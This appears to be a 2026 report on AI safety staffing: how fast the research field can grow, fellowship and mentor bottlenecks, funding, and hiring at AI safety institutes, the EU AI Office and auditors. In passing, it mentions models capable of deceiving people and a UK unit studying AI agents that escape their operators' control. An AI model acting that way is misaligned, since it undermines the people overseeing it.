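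Even so, more people can help with a problem that depends on one idea, if they try different approaches. Suppose each of 100 researchers has an independent 1% chance of finding the idea in a given year. The chance that at least one of them finds it that year is 63%. With 1,000 researchers, success is almost certain. But if those 1,000 researchers pursue only ten different approaches, and each approach has a 1% chance of working however many people try it, the chance of success is about 10%. For this kind of problem, the number of separate approaches matters more than the number of people, so recruiting from mathematics, neuroscience or computer security may help more than recruiting more people with the same training.

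Some delays stay the same length however many people work on a project. Researchers may have to wait for a training run to finish, for a developer to give them access to its new model, or for the results of an earlier experiment before they can choose the next one. If waiting takes up 30% of a project's time and the rest of the work can be divided perfectly among the staff, ten times the staff would make the project 2.7 times as fast, and unlimited staff would make it only 3.3 times as fast.

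### How quickly could the field grow?

At 21% a year, a field of 600 people would grow to 6,000 in about 12 years. Getting there in three years would require growth of about 115% a year, from 600 to 1,290, then 2,790, then 6,000. The third year would be the hardest, because about 3,200 newcomers would join a field of 2,800 people, many of whom would have been in it for less than two years.

Smaller targets are much easier to reach. The 1,750 FTEs from the task list would take nearly six years at the present growth rate, or three years at 43% a year. The 3,700 from the one-third proposal would take nine and a half years, or three years at 83% a year. McAleese probably missed a lot of people, which would lower the growth required. If the field had 1,000 technical FTEs in 2025, reaching 6,000 in three years would require growth of 82% a year rather than 115%.

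The field has grown faster than 21% a year before. 80,000 Hours estimates that it grew by 3,000% over the eight years to 2025, or roughly 54% a year. At that rate, a tenfold increase takes a little over five years. But this growth started from a few dozen people, and it is easier for thirty people to recruit and train fifteen newcomers than for 3,000 people to recruit and train 1,500. A wider mobilisation would also depend more on people who have never shown an interest in the subject.

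### A few exceptional people

Some people think headcount is the wrong target because progress comes mostly from very few researchers, such as Newton. If safety depends on a theoretical insight of that kind, a thousand competent engineers may contribute less than one person with the right idea, and a large programme could make things worse by giving that person management duties. 80,000 Hours claims that talent in the field is heavy-tailed, which fits this view.

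Founders may matter in the same way. *AI safety undervalues founders* argues that people who start organisations and training programmes multiply the output of everyone who works in them. Its author is a founder, acknowledges the conflict of interest, and calls the essay "hot takes". But the arithmetic supports at least part of the argument. McAleese's 67 active technical organisations average nine FTEs each. A field of 6,000 would need about 600 more organisations of that size, or much larger ones, and people to start and run them.

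Even on this view, if nobody can tell in advance who the exceptional people are, the way to find more of them is to bring in more people. If productivity follows a Pareto distribution, a common mathematical model of heavy tails, with a shape parameter of 2, the best of 6,000 researchers would on average be about 3.2 times as productive as the best of 600. This calculation assumes that only the single best person matters, yet it gives the same gain as a λ of 0.5.

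The disagreement depends largely on whether recruiters can identify exceptional people. In mathematics they probably can, because prizes and publications indicate ability fairly well, and a funder could approach fifty people by name. It is harder in a young field where good judgment about what to work on matters so much. A mobilisation could make individual offers to established scientists and recruit widely for everyone else. Because of the heavy tail, the number of people hired is not a sound measure of a programme's success.

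### Time instead of people

Amodei argues that AI companies should slow the growth of capabilities to give safety research more time. He believes that "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability, if used to advance alignment, could greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong. He thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023 because models then could not deceive people or act on their own in any coherent way, so researchers would have had little to study. Current models, in his view, do both good and bad things worth learning from. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, he would use the time for alignment, interpretability, more testing, and better day-to-day operations at the companies.

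Amodei runs one of the companies that a slowdown would affect, and he wants it coordinated so that developers lose no commercial advantage. The argument for delay is still strong. Delay gives more time to researchers who are already trained in the field. It also helps with work that extra people cannot speed up, such as a series of experiments that each depend on the last.

Suppose that dangerous capabilities are three years away and that there are 600 technical researchers, a number growing by 21% a year. The table uses a simple calculation to compare increasing the workforce tenfold over those three years with keeping the present growth rate and delaying the dangerous capabilities by a year or two. It shows the extra research from each option, measured in years of output from the original 600 people.

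| λ | Tenfold growth in three years | One year's delay | Two years' delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.7 | 2.0 | 4.3 |
| 0.5 | 2.2 | 1.4 | 2.9 |
| 0.2 | 0.6 | 1.1 | 2.3 |

If λ is 1, hiring adds about 4,600 person-years, compared with 1,200 for a one-year delay and 2,600 for a two-year delay. At 0.5, hiring is worth more than a one-year delay but less than a two-year delay. At 0.2, even a one-year delay is worth more than having ten times the staff. The comparison overstates the case for hiring, because it treats every recruit as fully productive from the first day, and for delay, because it assumes that somebody can bring one about.

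The measures companies have discussed so far would cause very little delay. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (November 2026) rejects a full pause and proposes legislation with speed limits, including a wait of 60 to 90 days before a developer could use a much more capable new model to improve the next one. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that this wait would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two months. Anthropic's experiment with a 14-day wait would postpone it by about two weeks if the company continued it, and delaying a single training run by six weeks would postpone dangerous capabilities by two or three days.

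Two months of work by 600 researchers is 100 person-years, two weeks is 23, and two or three days is three to five. A funder could match the two months by paying 100 extra researchers for a year, if they were as good as the existing ones. Lifland's figures come from a model with wide uncertainty, and he belongs to the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that favours a much longer slowdown. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years, and probably an agreement with China.

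Delay also carries a risk that the table leaves out. Gan distinguishes the danger of training a more capable model from the danger of having a model in use, which builds up each month. A slowdown prolongs the second danger and leaves the first unchanged, so it reduces risk only if researchers learn enough in the meantime. Adding researchers therefore makes extra time more useful, and vice versa. An extra year gives a field of 600 people 600 person-years of work, and a field of 6,000 people 6,000.

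Redirection could supply some of both, because it takes people from capabilities work. Gan assumes that the pace of capabilities research is proportional to the square root of its computing power, so halving the computing power cuts the pace by 29%. If the same rule held for staff, moving a third of capabilities researchers to safety would slow capabilities by about 18%, and progress that would have taken three years would take about three years and eight months. Capabilities would slow this much only if the companies left the old posts empty and their competitors did not speed up.

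## Why are most applicants turned away while employers report shortages?

Most applicants for AI safety work are near the start of their careers, while the employers who report shortages mostly want people who can work without supervision and supervise others. So the field can have both too many applicants and too few staff. But employers also turn down experienced people, sometimes after months of interviews and tests, so this mismatch is only part of the explanation.

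### From a course to a job

A student who wants to do technical safety research often starts in a university AI safety group or an online course from BlueDot Impact. She might then attend ARENA, a machine learning engineering bootcamp, and do a part-time remote project with SPAR, which pays no stipend and took about 300 people in one round. After that she could apply to MATS, a full-time fellowship of about three months. If her mentor thinks well of her work, a safety organisation may hire her as a junior researcher.

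More than 20 research fellowships have opened in recent years, and people who run such programmes expect 2,000 to 2,500 fellows to finish one in 2026. Some fellows do several. Candidates who have already published safety papers, or who have been through SPAR more than once, sometimes take places that would benefit a beginner more. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* proposes a grid that sorts fellowships by track and by how ready an applicant should be, so that programmes can direct rejected applicants to a more suitable one. The author filled in the grid with Claude's help and calls it "somewhat vibes based", but even a rough grid would help applicants who now get rejection emails without any advice.

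### How hard is it to get in?

MATS admitted 33% of applicants in summer 2022, its first open round, and 4.3% in summer 2025. The 2025 rate is about 7% when counting only people who completed every stage of the application. Many other fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants. Anthropic chose 32 fellows from over 2,000 applicants for one round, an acceptance rate below 1.6%. One of those fellows put the rate below 1.3%, which would require more than 2,460 applicants.

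Low acceptance rates exaggerate how many people the field loses. Strong candidates may apply to one or two programmes and get in, while weaker ones keep applying everywhere. Suppose 5,000 people each apply to eight programmes with 2,000 places in total. The programmes would accept 5% of applications, yet 40% of the people would get a place. No single programme can tell how many different people are applying across the field.

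A low acceptance rate also does no harm if few applicants are good enough. Several MATS mentors have said publicly that their applicants are very good, which suggests that the programme turns away people who could do useful work. However, some fellowships accept fewer people than they have room for.

People in the field disagree about what makes an applicant good enough. MATS says its fellows' technical ability has risen steadily, judging by mentors' ratings, coding tests and the jobs that fellows get. A critic who hires for Lightcone, the nonprofit that runs the forum LessWrong, thinks the typical fellow has got worse, and that half of a recent group could not explain why AI might threaten human survival. MATS disputes the figure of half but accepts that its mentors increasingly select for skill at running experiments rather than for knowledge of strategy. Both could be right, since they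 are judging different skills. A fellowship that picks the best 4% of experimenters may be rejecting people who would be better at deciding which experiments matter.

### Do fellows stay in the field?

MATS reports that 80% of its pre-2025 participants went on to work on AI safety and 10% founded an AI safety organisation. A quick tally of alumni from several programmes also found about 80%, but its compiler judged cases by eye, without a formal definition of AI safety work. *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* covers more than 600 alumni, over 200 of them from MATS and only 11 from the IAPS fellowship, so an average across the dataset would mostly describe MATS and a few other large programmes. It is still unclear how many of these alumni remain in the field one, two or three years later.

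The 80% figure almost certainly won't hold for everyone who finishes a fellowship in 2026. If it did, 1,600 to 2,000 fellows would need posts in a field of around 2,000 people. At the recent growth rate of about 20% a year, the field would add about 400 posts, and if one person in ten left, another 200 would open up. Those 600 openings would be enough for a quarter to a third of all the fellows, even if nobody else applied. The real share is a little higher, because some fellows are double-counted and others go back to finish a degree. The 80% figure also comes from MATS, which has a stronger reputation than most programmes, and from years when far fewer fellows were looking for work.

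The figure also doesn't show how much difference MATS made. The programme admits people who are already able and keen, and many of them would have found safety work without it. If half of those admitted would have, MATS raised the share working in safety from 50% to 80%. MATS's own review in 2024 concluded that the programme made a substantial difference. A more convincing test would follow the applicants who narrowly missed a place and count how many entered the field anyway.

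### The shortage of supervisors

In late 2025, MATS Research interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders about the staff they needed. Technical organisations were mainly short of senior people who could supervise others. Each supervisor can mentor only a few juniors before the quality drops, so even organisations with money to spare cannot take on many beginners. They look instead for people who can choose their own research questions and work alone from the first week.

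These employers give the most weight to recommendations from colleagues they trust, ahead of credentials, interviews and even publications, because a bad hire would waste scarce supervision. A large part of a fellowship's value is that a known researcher can watch a newcomer work for three months and then recommend them. Applicants without such a contact are at a disadvantage, however good their work is.

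Some larger organisations had senior staff with time to supervise new hires but could not get new posts approved. Turning safety research into working products requires years of experience with large software systems, so frontier developers often fill those jobs with their own engineers.

MATS Research describes its findings as a synthesis of impressions, not a quantitative study. It chose which organisations to interview, and it held few interviews about governance. But its main finding, that employers want senior researchers, is more believable because MATS trains mostly junior ones and has little to gain from reporting it.

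The shortage appears severe at METR, whose chief executive, Beth Barnes, told Business Insider in the summer of 2026 that it was limited by talent, not money. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* relays the interview and reports that METR had around 35 employees and was advertising salaries of up to $503,000. A Chinese account of the same interview, 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), adds that Barnes would ideally like the team to be many times larger.

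METR advertises base pay that competes with the top AI companies, but as a nonprofit it cannot offer shares, which may be worth more than the salary at a fast-growing company. So Barnes's claim is really that METR can't find enough people for what it can pay. METR also recruits outside the usual pipeline. Someone involved in its hiring once said that only two or three of the staff at the time had previously held full-time jobs in technical safety, though a commenter recognised about half the names on the staff list from years in the field.

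Demand for people like METR's staff may soon rise. Irwin (2026), in *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem*, describes a Massachusetts bill that would require yearly audits of AI companies and an independent evaluation of catastrophic risks about every four months. She reports that too few people have the skills the auditors need.

### Managers, operations staff, founders and grantmakers

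Research managers are among the scarcest people. They help fellows plan their projects, notice when fellows are stuck and keep the work moving between meetings with the mentor. Someone can do this well without being an outstanding researcher, but many who could do it apply for research posts instead.

Operations staff handle contracts, recruitment, finance and the other work of running an organisation. A good head of operations may allow an organisation to hire several more researchers. Organisations can usually find an accountant or a lawyer on the open market, but programme managers need to know the field, and the available candidates tend to lack either experience or interest in the mission. Recruiters say that a research post attracts dozens of qualified applicants, while a post outside research may attract hundreds of applicants, of whom five or fewer meet the basic requirements.

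These recruiters train generalists, so they have a reason to stress the shortage. But the training programmes are clearly skewed towards research. The 300 or so fellows outside research this year are spread across many kinds of job, and Kairos and Constellation planned a summer 2026 residency for generalists with 15 to 30 places.

The evidence for a shortage of founders is much weaker. Several organisations have reportedly searched a long time for a leader, and running a safety organisation is riskier than doing research, without much more pay or status. But no incubator (a programme that helps people start organisations) appears to have published evidence that it lacks good candidates. There might be plenty of potential founders but too little support for them.

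Perhaps only 30 to 60 people in the world assess AI safety grants for a living. Coefficient Giving expects about $1 billion from its main funding partner this year. If all these grantmakers worked only on that money, each would have to place about $17 million to $33 million. Grantmakers with that much to spend will be tempted to make large grants to organisations they already know, because a $50,000 grant to someone new can take as long to assess as a $5 million grant to a long-standing partner.

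The number of grantmakers can grow quickly. Longview Philanthropy went from four grantmakers to ten in a year, and Coefficient Giving's technical safety team tripled over the same period. Funders grow this fast partly by hiring people with little experience, some straight from graduate school. Critics object that these hires have seldom done the political advocacy they fund. One grantmaker replied that senior safety specialists usually do more good by staying in their existing jobs, and that even advocates get little feedback on which of their efforts worked.

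### Experienced people from other fields

Some experienced professionals from government, business and law, who seem an obvious source of managers, have struggled to move into AI safety. In 2026, two writers on AI safety careers interviewed 18 people trying to make this move and seven people on the hiring side. The candidates they described had about 15 years of experience on average, and many had spent hundreds of hours on courses, applications and unpaid projects. One went through eight stages over eight months for a job managing a small team. Another offered to volunteer and still found it hard to get in.

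Several employers asked candidates which events they had attended and programmes they had completed. These questions measure familiarity with the AI safety community, which someone who has spent twenty years running a government department is unlikely to have. A public health worker said several people had told her that former government employees were too rigid for AI safety, although she had often worked on new problems with little information.

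Employers can find it hard to tell which applicants would do the job well. One organisation received 670 applications for a single role. Spending 30 seconds on each would take less than six hours, but spending five minutes on each would take 56, so a recruiter might understandably look for a familiar name. Some applicants tailored their CVs so closely to the advert that they could not talk about the experience they had listed. Another organisation found that candidates with impressive operations backgrounds did surprisingly badly in work trials, while someone with a less obvious background did very well.

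Most of these interviewees came forward after reading an earlier article on the same problem, so people with bad experiences are probably overrepresented. Even so, some of the caution about hiring looks excessive. An organisation that leaves a post empty for eight months to avoid a bad hire is certain to lose eight months of work, while a probation period would limit the damage from a mistake. Caution makes more sense where one bad hire could leak a company's secrets or ruin a relationship with a legislator.

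### How fast can the number of mentors grow?

A simple model shows how supervision limits growth. The numbers are illustrative and do not come from data. Suppose each mentor trains four people a year, and 5% of those people become mentors themselves three years later. Each mentor's yearly group then eventually supplies 0.2 new mentors. If M is the number of mentors in a given year,

M(three years from now) = M(two years from now) + 0.2 × M(now)

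If the number of mentors grows by a constant factor g each year, this becomes g³ = g² + 0.2. The solution is g ≈ 1.15, or about 15% growth a year. The table shows how the result changes with the assumptions.

| Assumption | Yearly growth in mentors | Time to double |
|---|---|---|
| 4 trainees per mentor, 5% become mentors after 3 years | 15% | 5 years |
| The same, but 5% of mentors also leave each year | 11% | 6.5 years |
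| The same as the first row, but after 2 years | 17% | 4.4 years |
| 6 trainees per mentor, 5% become mentors after 3 years | 21% | 3.7 years |
| 4 trainees per mentor, 10% become mentors after 3 years | 25% | 3 years |
| 4 trainees per mentor, all become mentors after 3 years | 100% | 1 year |

If the number of mentors grew by 15% a year, it would grow more slowly than the technical workforce has been growing, and each mentor would have to look after more and more people. The 1,750-FTE task list would need growth of 43% a year, and for mentors to keep pace, 22% of trainees would have to become mentors, rather than 5%. A tenfold increase in three years would need growth of 115% a year, which the field could not sustain even if every trainee became a mentor. A mobilisation on that scale would therefore have to bring in mentors from elsewhere.

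At the model's ratio of four fellows per mentor, this year's 2,000 to 2,500 fellows would need 500 to 625 mentors, about as many people as McAleese counted in all of technical AI safety in 2025. His count is too low, and some mentors take far more than four fellows a year. Still, it seems likely that many fellows get only a little of a senior researcher's time, or have a mentor who is fairly new to the field.

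The model omits the effect of training quality on the share of trainees who become mentors. If mentors took eight trainees each and gave each one half as much attention, the 5% share might fall to 2% or less, and the field would eventually have fewer mentors.

### Better use of the people who apply

In the model, nobody who starts training today becomes a mentor before late 2029, so the useful remedies for the next three years are to increase the capacity of existing mentors or bring in new ones. Research managers increase the capacity of existing mentors. If a manager's help lets a mentor take six fellows instead of four, the number of places rises by half immediately. MATS has called for more research managers for this reason.

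New organisations are less certain to help. They create jobs, and they can give a post to a senior researcher whose present employer has frozen hiring. But each one needs someone to set its direction, and if that person stops supervising five people to found it, the field has less supervision for a year or so. A founder adds most if she comes from outside the field or isn't supervising anyone in her present job.

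Employers also want better ways to judge candidates. Some told MATS Research that three months is too short to distinguish researchers who can work independently from those who do well only under close supervision, but doubling the length of fellowships would halve the number of fellows each mentor could take in a year. Others asked for four-week work trials solely to test candidates, and expected to screen four to five times as many people that way. The shorter length accounts for only a threefold increase over a three-month fellowship, so mentors would also have to assess more people at once. Both longer fellowships and work trials exclude people who can't leave a job, and for a work trial people would have to leave one for only a chance of being hired.

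A cheaper option raised in the same interviews is for each fellow's mentor to complete a standard evaluation of the fellow's judgment, speed, communication and independence. Employers could then use these evaluations instead of testing candidates again. Mentors might inflate their ratings once fellows' careers depended on them, as professors already do in references, so employers would need to know how harshly each mentor usually rates fellows.

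Programmes could also share their best rejected candidates. A fellowship that runs out of mentors could send the next twenty people on its list straight to the interview stage of a similar programme. If 500 people each spend four hours applying for one post, 1,996 of the 2,000 hours go to unsuccessful applications, and sharing candidates would make some of that time useful.

### Research bounties

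Boyd Kane, who was about to start a MATS fellowship, proposed a way around the shortage of mentors. Organisations would post research questions on a public website with a cash reward for each answer, and anyone could try. Entrants would not need a mentor or housing, and they could infer from a $10,000 reward from Anthropic, for example, that a question was worth several months of work. Open-source software projects and security teams already pay bounties, and some use them to find people to hire.

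A mentor at MATS was pessimistic about bounties because checking answers takes so long. He expected an hour of mentoring to produce more research than an hour spent setting and judging bounties, and he doubted that many important questions are precise enough to make a good bounty. If he is right, bounties would use up the same senior time that fellowships do. Kane suggested a prediction market instead, where people would bet on whether a paper answering the question would reach a certain number of citations. The sponsor would bet that it wouldn't, and the researchers who wrote the paper would bet that it would, just before publication, so that they collected the sponsor's money if it reached that number. A commenter pointed out that citations favour people who already have academic contacts, and that a year is a long time to wait for a result. Kane was not fully convinced by the idea either.

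Entrants would also have to work unpaid. One researcher said he would accept £40,000 a year with a chance of a £20,000 bonus, but could not spend nine months working for a £60,000 bounty that he might not win. Nine months at £40,000 a year pays £30,000, so the bounty is worth as much on average only if he has at least a 50% chance of winning. If five equally good people try for it, each has a 20% chance and would receive £12,000 on average. Bounties would therefore attract people with savings or another income.

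They suit work that someone can check quickly, such as reproducing a published experiment or finding an input that defeats a safeguard, but are a poor fit for open-ended research, where judgment and mentoring matter most.

### Can new money become new staff?

The field's funding may soon increase. MIT Technology Review called Anthropic's recent share listing a blockbuster, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). People in AI safety had expected a listing to bring in more donations than grantmakers could handle, since employees and early investors who care about the subject could sell shares and donate the proceeds. How much they will give is uncertain, because companies usually stop employees from selling for some months after a listing and donors may choose other causes.

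METR's experience suggests that money alone won't fill posts. Business Standard reports that it has secured commitments of around $71 million over six months. If METR spent all of that on salaries, it could pay about 140 people, four times its present staff, at its top rate for a year. Yet Barnes was already saying that money was not the constraint. METR also refuses funding from frontier developers and their employees, according to 金融界, to stay independent of the companies it assesses. Donations from Anthropic's staff could therefore help it only indirectly, by funding other organisations so that independent funders had more left for METR.

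Extra fellowship places are easy to fund but do little if no one can supervise the fellows, so the money is better spent on supervisors. Suppose a funder had an additional $100 million a year. Sixty experienced researchers at METR's top salary would cost about $30 million. If each supervised four newcomers, the remaining $70 million would provide more than $290,000 a year for each of the 240 newcomers, enough for their pay and a good deal of computing power. The field would gain 300 people without taking mentors away from anyone already in training. The budget is plausible, but the funder would have to persuade sixty people to leave companies and universities, and METR has struggled to hire far fewer than that.

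## Where would the people for AI policy and regulation come from?

Most of the people for AI policy and regulation could come from existing regulators, law firms, audit firms and government departments. This work also needs technical researchers, who are much harder to recruit because they can earn several times as much at an AI company.

### What the jobs involve

A government model evaluator tests new AI models for dangerous abilities and tells officials what the results mean. Running a standard test is easier than the rest of the job. IFP explains that a model's score depends on the software around it, so evaluators have to try different set-ups to find the model's real limits. They then read hundreds of pages of its reasoning to check whether it solved a problem properly, found the answer by brute force, or failed because the question was faulty. In Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center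 for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), the researcher Sayash Kapoor describes an AI agent that books the right flight but makes a huge mistake along the way, which a tester who looked only at the booking would miss. People mostly learn to spot such mistakes by going through transcripts with an experienced colleague. Evaluators also have to know which official can act on a finding and how certain that official needs to be.

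The EU AI Office enforces the EU's AI Act and can demand documents, order changes and impose fines. Its lawyers have to know what to ask for and which procedural errors could lead a court to cancel a fine. The European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026) requires legal officers to have two or three years' experience in EU digital, competition or product safety law, including hands-on compliance work or investigations. They work on cases with engineers, who can tell from a company's test results which tests it left out.

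Independent auditors check whether a developer does what it has promised. Suppose a company promises to test every new model for knowledge of bioweapons before release. The auditor has to find out whether staff tested the final model or an earlier version, who saw the results, and whether anyone could overrule them. This takes some knowledge of how companies train models. It also takes the habit of asking for evidence even when an explanation sounds reasonable, which accountants learn over years of supervised work.

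Legislative staff need to know how a legislature works as well as what a law should do. In June 2026, a House committee was amending a bill on the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the small US agency that tests AI models. The bill's sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, offered an amendment to raise the agency's funding from $20 million a year to $100 million, then withdrew it. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that he thought the right amount was still uncertain. Sources in Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* blame a House rule that stops a bill from exceeding a spending ceiling, in this case $20 million. An adviser who knew AI well but didn't know the rule could have spent weeks on an amendment that had no chance of passing.

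Standards writers turn a general aim into a requirement that different companies can follow and an auditor can check. A rule to "test for cyber risk" has to specify which tools the testers use, how long they have, and which results count as dangerous. Committees write most standards, and their members often represent companies or governments with conflicting interests. The published text doesn't show which wordings the committee rejected or why, so newcomers learn this by attending meetings.

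### Staff and budgets at three public bodies

The UK's AI Security Institute has £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. In August 2025 it said it employed about 250 people, about 90 of them technical, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. McAleese counted only 50 technical FTEs there a month later, so outside counts may miss government staff as well as company staff. If five countries each had an institute with 100 technical staff, government testing would need 500 people instead of the 250 in the earlier task list.

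The institute will probably grow. The UK's October 2026 Budget gave it an additional £120 million, as Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026) reports, and put £40 million into a new unit to investigate AI agents that escape their operators' control. If the institute still has 250 staff, it now spends about £264,000 per employee, including computing and grants. At that rate, the £120 million would pay for about 150 more people if it covers three years.

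CAISI, which the US government renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence this autumn, is much smaller than the UK institute. It does not seem to publish a headcount, but Transformer reported in July that the UK institute had more than three times CAISI's staff, which would put CAISI below about 80 people. Congress gives CAISI $10 million a year, and a temporary loan raised its 2026 funding to about $15 million. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) reports a request to raise its budget from $11 million to $28 million in the 2027 financial year. Congress had not decided by mid-November, when the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Making appropriations for the Departments of Commerce and Justice* (2026) was still a draft.

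The EU AI Office has more than 140 staff, over 40 of them in its safety unit, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. An outside estimate reported in 2025 put its budget at about €46.5 million. The compliance and safety units have 71 people between them, and the Commission expects to add about 40 in 2027, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*. The new posts depend on the 2027 budget and would bring the total to about 110, little more than half of the 200 that Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament, called the minimum for these units.

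### What would $100 million a year buy?

The Great American AI Act, which Obernolte and Representative Lori Trahan released as a discussion draft in June 2026, would authorise $100 million a year for CAISI. IFP's cost estimates can be used to convert that into a number of staff. IFP puts the full cost of one post at about $350,000, adds 10% for other overheads, and then adds 18% of that total for contracts and computing, which comes to about $454,000 per person.

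| Yearly budget | Where the figure comes from | Staff it would pay for |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | Present funding from Congress | 22 |
| $20 million | Obernolte's CAISI bill | 44 |
| $28 million | 2027 budget request | 62 |
| $84 million | IFP's estimate for all of CAISI's assigned work | 185 |
| $100 million | Great American AI Act draft | 220 |

The estimate for the present budget could be too low, since CAISI can borrow staff from other agencies.

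The $100 million is still a proposal. By July, the draft had almost no chance of passing in the current Congress, largely because it would have overridden many state AI laws. Its sponsors were trying to pass parts of it separately. Obernolte's CAISI bill, with $20 million a year, had cleared its House committee unanimously. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Trahan is now reworking the FRONTIER Act, another bill she wrote with Obernolte, and may proceed without him. Her version would require audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. Democrats will control both chambers from January, and any bill that has not passed by then will have to start again. Even if a bill authorises money for an agency, the agency receives it only if Congress also appropriates it.

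### How many auditors would Illinois need?

Illinois has already created demand for auditors. Under SB 315, which the governor signed on 6 July 2026, large developers must hire an independent third party to audit their compliance every year from 1 January 2028 (Skadden, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). These are developers that train frontier models and had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. According to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, the law covers any developer whose models people in Illinois can use, which in effect means every major one in the world.

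SB 315's audits check whether a company follows its own safety framework. Under the draft Great American AI Act, auditors licensed by CAISI would also judge whether the company's measures are adequate against catastrophic risks, according to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*. That would take more technical work, because the auditors couldn't just compare the company's conduct with its framework.

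Nobody has yet done an audit under SB 315, so the inputs below are guesses. The calculation assumes that auditors spend 75% of their time on audits and the rest on training, administration and finding clients. It also assumes one support worker for every eight auditors.

| | SB 315, light audit | SB 315, thorough audit | Audit of adequacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | 8 | 10 | 15 |
| Auditors per team | 6 | 10 | 20 |
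| Months per audit | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Person-years of auditing | 8 | 33 | 150 |
| Auditors employed | 11 | 44 | 200 |
| Total with support staff | 12 | 50 | 225 |

Fifty people is a reasonable estimate of the staff SB 315 would require. If half of the auditors needed a strong background in AI, the law would create about 22 technical jobs, and the rest could come from accounting and computer security firms. The Massachusetts bill has more frequent checks, with about three independent evaluations a year for each developer. If each evaluation took a team of eight six weeks, the bill would require another 45 people.

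If all ten developers needed their audits in the same four months, ten full teams would have to work at once, which would require 100 auditors instead of 44. Regulators could avoid much of this increase by staggering the deadlines.

Audit firms can probably afford these people. At $350,000 each, 50 staff would cost $17.5 million a year, or $1.75 million per developer. That is 0.35% of the revenue of the smallest company the law covers. Because developers pay for the audits, audit firms can offer salaries that governments can't match. Illinois also needs people who understand the audit reports, because its Emergency Management Agency and attorney general enforce the law.

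### Routes into the work

The UK's extra money, the EU's 40 posts, a $28 million CAISI and the Illinois audits would create roughly 280 jobs, compared with the about 500 people McAleese counted in non-technical work in 2025. About 36% of the UK institute's staff were technical that year. If a third to a half of the jobs are technical, filling all 280 would take 90 to 140 researchers and engineers and 140 to 190 people with other skills.

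Experienced professionals could fill most of the non-technical posts. The EU AI Office is looking for lawyers, paralegals and operations specialists as well as technologists, and it values experience in data protection, competition and product safety. The former officials who struggled to get jobs at AI safety organisations have the sort of background these posts require.

Policy fellowships bring in people at an earlier stage. The Federation of American Scientists' *Meet the Fellows Exploring Public Policy at the AI Frontier* (2026) reports 3,700 applicants for one year's AI safety policy fellowship. It is hard to find out what fellows do afterwards, because the alumni data described earlier include only 11 people from the IAPS policy fellowship and published placement results for other AI policy fellowships are scarce.

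Short government tours suit technologists who would not accept a permanent pay cut. Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, told a House committee in July that CAISI should be able to recruit talented people for "tours of duty". But if each tour lasts two years, an agency of 100 has to hire 50 people a year. If each new hire needs six months to learn the work, the agency loses a quarter of its capacity to training.

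US agencies can avoid some hiring rules by borrowing staff on secondment from one another, and from universities and some nonprofits under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act. IFP considers secondments a piecemeal solution that could not staff even a small version of CAISI. CAISI has also invited guest researchers, according to NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI*.

Special pay scales can help with senior posts. IFP bases its estimates on a salary of $195,200 a year, the top step of the highest ordinary federal grade in Washington. It says CAISI would have to pay team leads more, using existing exceptions for scientific and senior staff. METR's advertised maximum salary is $503,000, more than two and a half times the $195,200 IFP uses.

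### How the UK institute hired from companies

Several of the AI Security Institute's leaders came from the companies whose models it tests. Geoffrey Irving, its chief scientist, previously worked at Google DeepMind, and Jade Leung led OpenAI's governance team. Leung became the institute's vice-chair in September 2026, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026).

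The government set up the institute to operate like a start-up, with £100 million and freedom from much of the usual bureaucracy. It can hire people of nearly all nationalities for many technical roles. It also offers them priority use of public supercomputers and access to unreleased models from competing developers, access that is hard to get at any single company.

The institute has been able to pay above typical civil service rates, according to Transformer, which gives no figures. Its average salary must be well below the £264,000 it spends per employee, since that figure also includes computing and grants. The institute had all these advantages from early on, so we can't tell how much of its success came from pay. Well-known researchers may also have attracted others.

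### Pay, citizenship and slow hiring

Unlike the UK institute, the EU AI Office has a law to enforce, but it has found recruitment harder. Its 2025 job adverts offered lightly taxed salaries of $55,000 to $120,000, while technical staff at leading AI companies can earn seven figures. It can hire only EU citizens, and candidates for the 2027 posts must also know two EU languages, pass an official test and move to Brussels. Siddhi Pal, a researcher at the think tank Interface, says the pool of European AI talent is very small, and that many of these experts have moved to the United States or prefer cities such as London and Paris.

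There is also political pressure to balance staff nationalities. The European Commission (2026) says it recruits strictly on merit and reserves no posts for any nationality, but András Baneth, a consultant on EU staffing, suspects an unwritten wish for a broad mix.

Hiring takes several months, and some candidates accept other jobs while they wait. In autumn 2025, the office still had no lead scientific adviser, about nine months after applications closed. The 2027 contracts initially last one year and can be extended to six years in total. One year offers little security to someone who would have to leave a permanent job and move abroad.

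Most US federal civil service jobs require citizenship, and work with classified information requires a security clearance. CAISI leads unclassified evaluations, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, so some of its staff may not need a clearance. IFP wants CAISI to use classified intelligence as well, which would make the agency more useful but narrow its pool of recruits.

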